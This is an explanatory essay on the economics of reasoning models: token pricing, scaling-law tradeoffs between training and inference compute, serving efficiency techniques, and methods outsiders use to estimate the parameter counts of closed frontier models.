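# Cheap reasoning models: do AI gains come from scale, inference compute or efficiency?

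## What reasoning models are and what it costs to run them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the most capable models have worked this way since. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2024 and 2025, reaching a fixed benchmark score became roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper per year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3 to 18 times per year.

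GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, fits both halves of the pattern. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $3.26 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, a set of tests, at maximum reasoning effort. That is about 60% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less than half the $7.63 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost per task for the same score.

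People who follow the field disagree about what explains such figures. Developers may have found better algorithms, shrunk their networks, accepted thinner profit margins, or improved answers by using more computation on each question. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how developers make the models and what users pay for.

### From next-token prediction to chains of thought

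Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computation. A neural network learns to predict the next token, a short word or part of one, in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but pre-training rewards only good predictions of the next token, not correct solutions to problems.

Reinforcement learning, or RL training, comes afterwards. The developer gives the model tasks, often ones whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and adjusts the network to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely.

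Before o1, users had found that a language model did better on puzzles if they told it to think step by step, writing out a chain of thought. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison traces this trick to a May 2022 paper. It helps because a network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out the intermediate steps allows more computation, and each step can build on the ones before. For o1, OpenAI applied RL training to the chain of thought itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes and to drop an approach that was not working.

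On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. When OpenAI let o1 try each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83%. With 1,000 attempts and a separate scoring function to pick among them, it reached 93%. The same trained network produced all three o1 scores, so the gains above 74% came from using more computation on each problem. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more RL training and with more time per answer. It plotted both results with a logarithmic axis for computation, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount.

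Progress has been faster since September 2024. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. The gap suggests that reasoning matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra training and how much from the longer answers.

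### What a user pays for

Providers charge by the token, at different rates for different kinds. Output tokens are the ones the model writes, including the chain of thought, even where the provider hides it. Input tokens are the ones it reads: the question, any documents, the results of tools it has used. A model that works through a task in many steps has to take in the whole record again at every step, so providers store the processed record in a cache and charge much less for tokens that come from there. The bill for a task is then a plain sum:

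cost per task = (new input tokens × input price) + (tokens written to the cache × cache-write price) + (tokens read from the cache × cache-read price) + (output tokens × output price)

Astra's list prices are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount for cache reads and a 25% surcharge for cache writes. At maximum effort, it generates about 27,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, which cost $1.35. So about $1.90 of the $3.26 cost per task must be for input.

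Input accounts for this much of the cost because models process far more tokens than they generate. For a different edition of the index, which has its own costs per task, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens, or about 31 input tokens for each output token. At list price, the output would cost $2,715, while the input would cost $16,800 if none of it came from the cache and $1,680 if all of it did. Whether input or output costs more therefore depends heavily on how much of the input is cached.

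How much cached tokens add to the cost also depends on the test. Gundlach and colleagues calculated their benchmark costs the same way, by multiplying token counts by prices. They could ignore cached tokens on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that a model answers in one go. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software over many steps, cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost.

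A change in cost per task reflects changes in both token prices and the number of tokens used. Astra's token prices are 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cost per task on the Intelligence Index is only about 1.6 times as high. Dividing 1.6 by 2.5 gives 0.64, so Astra must have used about a third fewer tokens, weighted by their prices. Comparing only list prices would therefore overstate the increase in cost. It could also understate the cost of a model that has cheap tokens but uses a great many of them.

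The two trends at the start of this section are compatible because total cost depends on both the price of computation and the amount used. In a made-up example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold, but gaining one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Users can also choose how much computation to buy. Astra costs $0.82 per task at its lowest effort setting, a quarter of the price at its maximum setting, but scores lower.

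### One-off costs and costs per use

The token price reflects the computation involved, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single multiplications or additions. As a rule of thumb, one token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter the network uses. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* explains that each weight in use contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. A layer of the network multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights and adds up the products, so a grid with a million weights takes about a million multiplications and a million additions. Attention, the mechanism by which the network draws on earlier tokens, requires further operations, and their number grows with the length of the text.

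Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts, so only some of the parameters are in use at a time. Epoch AI's table of models lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus as 397B-A17B, which means it has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active ones. Each token therefore takes about 34 billion FLOP, compared with nearly 800 billion if the model used all its parameters. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about 340 trillion FLOP.

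The dollar cost of running a model depends on more than FLOP, however. A provider has to hold all 397 billion parameters in memory, and chips spend much of their time fetching weights and passing data to each other. In one configuration that Epoch AI worked through, part of the traffic between chips took 2.7 milliseconds per token, compared with about 5 for the arithmetic. Generating tokens faster also costs more per token. Erdil (2025) models this trade-off in *Inference economics of language models*, and it means two companies could serve an identical network at quite different costs.

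Training is a different kind of expense. It takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token of training text, by another common rule of thumb, because adjusting the weights takes further computation on top of the prediction itself. The developer pays this once. Inference, which is the running of the finished model, costs money at every use. If training costs F, each task costs c to run, and users bring n tasks, the average cost of a task is

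F/n + c

As a model is used for more tasks, the training cost per task shrinks towards zero, while the cost of running it for each task stays the same. A $1 billion training run adds $1 to the cost of each task if there are a billion tasks, and ten cents if there are ten billion. If each task also takes $3 of computation, that amount is the same at either volume.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that RL training started out so small next to pre-training that a developer could multiply it by 10 or even 100 before doubling the total training computation. Making every answer ten times longer, however, multiplies a cost that recurs with each use. Ord adds that the big companies were already starting to spend more computation on serving customers than on training. That does not seem to be true of Anthropic, although the distinction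 between one-off and recurring costs still holds. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates from the company's stock-market prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took most of the rest.

### Three sources of better performance

A developer who wants a more capable model can use more computation to train it, through a larger network, more text or more RL training. A larger network also takes more computation to run, because each additional active parameter adds 2 FLOP per token. More text or more RL training does not change the computation per token if the network stays the same size.

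The developer or the user can instead use more computation on each task at inference time, which is called inference scaling. This usually means a longer chain of thought, but it also includes repeated attempts, such as o1's 64 attempts at each exam problem. The extra tokens are added directly to the bill.

The remaining source of gains is better methods, which get better results from the same computation or the same results from less. Some apply to training, such as cleaner data or a better network design. Others make the finished model cheaper to run, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* lists several. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one (distillation), use engineering techniques that reduce the cost of each token, or train a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer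 chips also lower costs, but they are not progress in methods because they make each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations.

In practice the three are hard to separate. RL training is a training cost, but Ord thinks most of its benefit comes from enabling the model to make good use of a longer chain of thought, which users pay for with every question. If a method halves the cost of a token, a developer may double the length of the answers. The cost of an answer then stays the same while the score goes up, and it is not obvious which of the two changes to credit.

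### What outsiders cannot see

Someone inside a laboratory could probably work out the split easily. Outsiders know the list prices, the benchmark scores and often the number of tokens, but for most of the leading closed models they don't know the number of parameters, the training compute or the margin on each token. A price of $50 per million tokens is consistent with either a large network sold near cost or a small one sold at a large profit.

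Anthropic's prospectus is a partial exception. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. More efficient models may explain part of this increase. But customers also wanted more computing than Anthropic's chips could deliver, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this shortage held down serving costs. The figures cover the whole company rather than any single model, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing between training, research and serving.

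The next quarter's results changed for reasons that had little to do with model efficiency. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to computing capacity it had bought on expensive short-term contracts. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Even when companies comment on a particular model, they tend not to separate the effect of price cuts from that of efficiency gains. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 through "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency", without saying how much each contributed.

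Part of the reasoning is also hidden from users. When OpenAI launched o1, it showed them a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Users can count the tokens they pay for but can't check what those tokens contributed. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to study because their size is public and competition between providers should keep their prices near cost. The evidence on other models is indirect, so Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the prices and resources behind their scores.

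It remains unclear whether cheaper models come from better algorithms or smaller networks, and whether better models come from larger-scale training or more thinking at each use. The answer to each question may be both. Algorithms and network size are also linked, because a developer can hardly shrink a network without losing ability unless better methods or longer training make up for the missing parameters. Forecasts depend on the answers because if progress relies on ever longer chains of thought, the cost of every task will keep rising, while progress from better methods or one-off training may not have that effect.

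## Why a model of given ability gets cheaper to run

The price of a given level of ability can fall because the developer uses a smaller network, each token costs less to produce on the same network, the model needs fewer tokens, or the provider accepts less profit. Several of these often happen at once.

### Shrinking the network

One way to get the same ability from a smaller network is overtraining, in which the developer trains it on far more text than would make sense if training were the only expense. A scaling law, which predicts performance from the size of a network and the amount of training text, shows roughly how much more. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, together with a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla:

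L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, and the other two terms are the loss added because both are finite.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper by Hoffmann's team and found that the paper's formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the numbers too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

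Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its network penalty is 0.0815, its text penalty is 0.0752, and its total loss is 1.974. If a developer cuts the network to a third of its size, 23.3 billion parameters, the network penalty rises to 0.1194. To keep the loss at 1.974, the text penalty has to fall by about half, to 0.0373. That takes 6.8 times as much text, or 9.5 trillion tokens.

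Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 6.8/3, or about 2.3. Each token that the finished model processes takes a third of the computation. The same calculation for other sizes shows how quickly the exchange gets worse:

| Parameters | Training tokens for the same loss | Training compute | Compute per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1× |
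| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3× | 1/2 |
| 23.3 billion | 9.5 trillion | 2.3× | 1/3 |
| 14 billion | about 140 trillion | about 20× | 1/5 |

A model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters cannot match Chinchilla however much text it is trained on, because its network penalty alone is larger than Chinchilla's two penalties combined.

For a popular model, the compute saved in use soon exceeds the extra compute spent on training. By the FLOP rules in the previous section, the 23.3-billion-parameter version takes about 7.5 × 10^23 more FLOP to train but saves 93 billion FLOP per token, so it makes up the difference after about 8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI cites a claim by Google that it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, which would be 8 trillion tokens in less than two hours. Developers do overtrain heavily. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about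 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

The exact multiples are uncertain. Hoffmann's training runs used at most 500 billion tokens, so the 9.5 trillion figure extrapolates to 19 times that amount. On one set of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's errors in extrapolating to more text were about twice those of a newer law. The multiples also depend on the choice of fit. With Hoffmann's own unrounded numbers, the threefold cut takes only three times the text and no extra training compute. The corrected fit is more credible, partly because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes, it agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann's team used.

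Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimate that on most tasks a developer can reduce inference compute at least tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. The threefold cut in the example needs less extra training compute than that, but going from a third of the original inference compute to a fifth multiplies training compute by almost nine. For overtraining alone, Villalobos and Atkinson used the uncorrected formula and found that a fivefold cut takes about 16 times the training compute, which is close to the last row of the table. They also give an example in which a hundredfold increase in training compute reduces Chinchilla's inference compute tenfold. This is impossible under the corrected fit, because the network would have 7 billion parameters, which is below the minimum.

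A tenfold saving therefore needs other techniques. One is pruning, in which the developer deletes the least important weights after training and then trains the rest again. Repeating this until a tenth of the weights are left, with 20% of the remaining weights removed each round, takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. This estimate comes from vision models and may not hold for language models.

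The exchange also works in the other direction, since a less heavily trained reasoning model can partly catch up by thinking longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while the more heavily trained ones needed 111,300. The ratio of about 14 is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated, though it comes from only one benchmark.

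Distillation also produces a smaller network, by training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI expects limits here too, because a network below some size is probably too small for general work as an agent, however good the model it learns from. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in price for a given ability may overstate the real savings.

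### Cheaper tokens from the same network

A mixture of experts reduces the computation for each token without making the network smaller. However, the chips may still have to read most of the experts from memory. According to a formula from Erdil, if each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, a batch of 100 requests uses about 96% of the experts. Batching therefore keeps the reduction in arithmetic but removes almost all of the reduction in memory traffic.

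A model generates its output one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its weights from memory again for each token. Batching lets one fetch serve many users. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Fetching the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per token, whether the rack is answering one user or several hundred. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 870 milliseconds of rack time for a single user. With 100 users, the rack time per answer falls to about 9 milliseconds, and with 870 users to 1.5. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and larger batches don't reduce the rack time per answer any further.

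These figures assume perfect hardware. When Epoch AI calibrated against real systems, its estimate of the rack's total output fell by more than a third. Measured savings at smaller scales are also more modest. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of a medical model, WiNGPT, in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests made serving 2.6 times cheaper. Those tests began with requests already in batches, so they left out the steepest part of the fall in cost.

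Low-precision weights reduce the amount of data to fetch. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a provider can round it to 8 or 4 bits. This keeps the number of parameters the same but may reduce quality. Erdil estimated the effect for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, assuming each Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 per hour. A million tokens would cost $0.70 with 16-bit weights, $0.37 with 8-bit weights and $0.23 with 4-bit weights. Speed would rise from 83 to 122 tokens per second.

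With long texts, the main expense shifts from the weights to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the system doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. The system has to read this cache for every token it writes, and batching doesn't help because each user has a separate cache. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes, and Erdil calculates that these reads alone cost about $6 per million output tokens.

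DeepSeek-V3 uses a technique called latent attention to compress the cache to about 60 kilobytes per token. Erdil expects this to make the model around six times cheaper to run than Mistral Large 2 on long texts at low speeds, though the attention step takes about four times as much arithmetic. With sparse attention, each new token draws on only a selection of the earlier ones, so there is less to read and less to calculate. Both techniques lower the cost per token, and they help most with agents and long chains of thought.

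Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, keeps those before the first rejection and replaces the rejected token with one of its own. The acceptance rules give the output exactly the same statistical distribution as if the main model had generated it alone. If each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted and the draft model guesses five tokens at a time, Erdil's formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass. Epoch AI estimates that the technique increases total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, as long as fetching data is the bottleneck.

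Newer chips lower the cost of a token without changing the model. Erdil found that each of the three Nvidia generations up to the H100 allowed about 25% more tokens per second at the same cost per token. Comparing chips by FLOP alone can understate the gain, because memory and the links between chips also matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from buying more chips, so neither measures a fall in cost.

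### Fewer tokens and lower margins

A model can also reach the same answer with less reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for about the same score, according to Epoch AI. The number of tokens fell by a factor of more than eight, but the cost fell only by a factor of about three because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. Epoch AI adds that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out any steps, and that this may require larger networks. Shorter reasoning can therefore come with a higher price per token.

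A company can lower its price by accepting a smaller margin, but the model still costs the same to run. In 2024, by Erdil's estimate, companies serving the open-weight Llama 3 models appeared to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent, so they had little room for cuts. Anthropic has much more room if Tom's Hardware is right that it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs. On that company-wide figure, its prices could fall almost sevenfold before it lost money serving customers. Such cuts can't continue for long, because once the margin is gone, any further cut has to come from lower costs.

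### Why a fast model need not be small

Small networks tend to be faster. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, other things being equal. By this rule, a provider that can run an 8-billion-parameter model at 400 tokens per second could run a 70-billion-parameter model at 135 and a 405-billion-parameter model at 56. Erdil found real services consistent with this.

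But a provider can also make the same network faster by spending more on each user. On a single chip, serving fewer users per batch wastes capacity and barely increases speed, because an H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to fetch 70 billion 8-bit weights whether it serves one user or 300. To go faster, the provider has to divide the weights among more chips, so that each has less to fetch. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the network, and they exchange more data when there are more users in the batch. Fast service therefore takes many chips and small batches, so each user has to pay for a larger share of the hardware.

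Running a model faster can cost far more per token. In one efficient setup that Erdil calculated for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, seven chips serve 136 requests at once, each at 107 tokens per second, for $0.27 per million tokens. The model's top speed is 189 tokens per second, with 24 chips working on a single request, which costs about $70 per million tokens at the same rental price per chip. Adding more chips would make it slower, because the extra time they spent waiting for each other would outweigh the time saved on fetching.

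Anthropic sells a faster service that its *Fast mode* documentation describes as the same model with "a faster inference configuration", producing up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. Vercel, which resells access to the models, says fast mode allocates more compute to each request rather than using a smaller model. Someone who applied the square-root rule to the speed alone would wrongly conclude that the fast version had about a sixth of the parameters.

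When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By November, fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 cost only twice the standard price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run models quickly, or it may have accepted a smaller profit on fast mode.

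Fable 5.2 at its standard setting is also up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and its list price is 20% lower. A change in batch size alone can't explain both, because it would make the model either faster and more expensive to run or slower and cheaper. Anthropic must have lowered its margin or its costs. A smaller network, better serving methods or newer chips would each have lowered costs.

### Better algorithms or a smaller base model?

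A cheap new model can be the result of both better algorithms and a smaller base model, though commentators often ask which of the two is responsible. Better algorithms may explain how a small model came to be so good. They can also make a model cheaper to run without shrinking the network, as speculative decoding and cache compression do.

If a new model with 30 billion parameters matches last year's model with 100 billion, the developer may have found better methods, such as cleaner data or an improved design. DeepSeek-V3 is a plausible example. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits latent attention, a mixture-of-experts design and training to predict several tokens at once with helping it become the best open model of its time, with a tenth of Llama 3's training compute. Such methods should also improve a large network with a full training budget,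 so a cheap model built with them is a sign that a stronger flagship is possible, even without more computation.

The developer may instead have used familiar methods and trained for longer. In that case, the cheap model shows that the company was willing to spend more on training to save on serving, but it isn't evidence of a stronger flagship. The extra compute could also have produced a better model. In the Chinchilla example, using the same 2.3-fold increase in training compute for both a larger network and more text would have reduced the loss from 1.974 to about 1.953. Training for longer to save on serving also gets more expensive each time it is repeated, as the table shows, and eventually stops working.

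A small model may also have learned from a large one, a process called distillation. Its training and serving costs then leave out the cost of training the large model. Distillation can spread the large model's abilities to cheaper models, but it is a poor way to exceed them, so the next good small model depends on the next large one. If companies stopped training larger models, existing abilities would probably keep getting cheaper for a while, but distillation would do little to produce new ones.

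A real release may involve all three, so an outsider with a reliable parameter count would still need to know how much computation went into training and whether there was a teacher model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how companies with far less computation than the leaders try to stay close by using it more efficiently. If some of them also train their models on the leaders' outputs, their low training budgets make their methods look better than they are.

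It also matters whether progress makes existing abilities cheaper or adds new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems doing AI research. It defines efficiency as research output per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability as the share of tasks AI can do at all. In this model, improving efficiency alone is like adding workers of the same skill. Automated tasks speed up until the work that only humans can do limits progress. If only capability improves, progress is limited because the same chips have to cover more tasks. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers, both efficiency and capability have to improve fast enough.

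This happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that AI never takes over every research task. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty, and the published estimates he used differ by a factor of ten.

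## Estimates of how large the leading models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders have to infer whether a cheap model is also a small one. If the leading models shrank while their abilities grew, the gains must have come from something other than size, but if the models have since started to grow again, size may explain part of the recent progress.

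Figures for the size of the leading models vary widely in how much evidence supports them. Disclosed figures come from the developer. Outsiders calculate estimated figures from something they can measure, such as a model's speed or its answers to test questions. Conjectured figures rest on rumours or on assumptions about a company's hardware and training.

### Price, speed, memory and training compute

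A larger network costs more to run, so a low price per token suggests a small network. The main source of error is the profit margin. Suppose two companies run identical networks at a cost of $3 per million tokens. If one keeps half of its revenue after serving costs, it charges $6, and if the other keeps 85%, it charges $20. Anyone who assumed equal margins would conclude that the second company's model cost over three times as much to run.

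A model that is both fast and cheap is probably small. Speed alone is weaker evidence of size, because a provider can also run a large model faster at a higher cost per token, as Anthropic does with its fast mode.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this reasoning to GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and generated 100 to 150 tokens per second per user. The older GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply a company could run scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour. GPT-4o's price and speed fitted a network about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also depends on an unconfirmed figure for GPT-4's size.

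The memory in a company's servers gives a rough upper limit on the size of its models. To serve a model quickly and cheaply, the company has to hold all of the model's weights in the memory of chips that can exchange data quickly. The actual model may be much smaller than this limit, or larger if the company accepts slower or more expensive service.

The remaining indirect method starts from training compute, which is about 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. Anyone who knows the compute and can guess the number of tokens can calculate the number of active parameters. That guess is unreliable because developers overtrain, using more tokens than is compute-optimal for the model's size. A run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a model with a trillion active parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, or one with 250 billion trained on 400 trillion. The method also doesn't give the total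 number of parameters.

### What a model has memorised

Several studies from 2026 estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store facts such as the year in which a minor museum opened. It stores them in its weights, and experiments suggest a network can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

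*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, covering facts such as the founding years of institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. Li used this trend to estimate the sizes of closed models from their accuracy. When Li left each open model out of the fit in turn and predicted its size, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

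Small errors in the score lead to large errors in the estimated size, because accuracy rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. One percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 16% more parameters, and ten points to more than four times as many. Li's 90% range therefore extends about threefold in each direction. Refusals add further error, since a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know. Without extended reasoning, the estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

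One advantage of recall over other test scores is that better training methods hardly seem to affect it. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored no higher on recall of obscure facts than older ones of the same size. But on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, open models gained about 2 points per month at constant size, so a high reasoning score is a poor guide to the size of the network. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also found that recall rises with the logarithm of total parameters, which explained 71% of the variation in recall among 28 models. However, Llama models were consistently above the trend, while Gemma and Qwen models were below it. A developer's choice of data or training procedure can therefore make a model look larger or smaller than it is.

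The estimates for closed models have already changed a great deal. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique by two readers who reran the code, found two serious problems. First, the scoring rule subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, which the paper said it did not do. This raised small models' scores, because they guess more, and flattened the line Li extrapolated from. Second, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, a figure the critics did not trust either.

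Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The critics' figure is at the bottom of that range. The largest open model in the calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the central estimate also extrapolates to about three times the size of any model Li could check.

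*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it has memorized famous texts, which nearly every developer's training data should contain. The model receives 4 to 24 tokens from one of 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* or the Bible, and must predict the next word. For each of 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, the estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size. For mixtures of experts, the method gives only a lower bound, which held for all 16 models tested but was often far too low. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its bound is 111 billion.

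Nikolić estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters and GPT-5.4 at least 111 billion. The bound for GPT-5.4 is the same as for GPT-4o, which came out about two years earlier. OpenAI may have kept its standard models at a similar size, but the bounds are so loose that GPT-5.4 could also be several times larger.

Both Li and Nikolić try to estimate total parameters, not active ones, so even a reliable estimate of several trillion would not show that a model was expensive to run.

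### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI disclosed the sizes of its early models. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, outside analysts use a figure of about 1.8 trillion. This is a conjecture based on rumours, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Erdil argued that the growth in model size had reversed by December 2024. He estimated that GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The Sonnet estimate depends more on assumptions about profit. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and generated about 60 tokens per second. A very efficient provider might have run even the original GPT-4 at that price and speed without losing money, so these figures imply that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4 only if Anthropic was charging well above cost.

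The strongest evidence came from open-weight models, whose sizes are disclosed. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, and both outperformed the original GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks. So developers could by then match GPT-4 with a far smaller network, regardless of GPT-4o's exact size.

Li's test suggests a smaller decline. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters on the revised line. That is a 1.6-fold reduction, compared with ninefold in Erdil's account. The error ranges include Erdil's figure for each model, so the result doesn't rule out his estimates, but it doesn't support a reduction as large as ninefold.

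Erdil gave four reasons for the reversal:

- Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so serving costs mattered more, and developers had reason to overtrain small models or distil them from large ones.
- Developers had followed a 2020 scaling law that recommended very large networks trained on relatively little text. The Chinchilla law of 2022 recommended smaller networks and more text for the same budget.
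- Long chains of thought made fast, cheap tokens more valuable.
- Developers began to spend computation on generating better training text, which raises training compute without enlarging the network.

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, partly because the change of scaling law could happen only once. He gave an 80% probability that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. It is hard to say whether Erdil was right, because Li's estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion parameters, and GPT-4's supposed 1.8 trillion is well inside that range.

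GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the large exception. OpenAI did not disclose its size. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, conjectures that OpenAI trained it on about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using 6 × 10^26 FLOP. He estimates that the most efficient model for that much compute would have had about 900 billion active parameters and 7 trillion in total, though he says GPT-4.5 may have been smaller.

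Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Some commentators concluded that scaling was dead, but Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, insisted that pre-training was not dead.

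### Did server memory keep models small?

Nesov's explanation is that companies lacked the hardware to serve larger models. *Musings on reported cost of compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) says that OpenAI was probably still relying mostly on eight-chip Nvidia servers with 0.64 to 1.44 terabytes of memory each. Data moves more slowly between servers than between chips in the same server, so a model spread over many servers is slower or more expensive to run.

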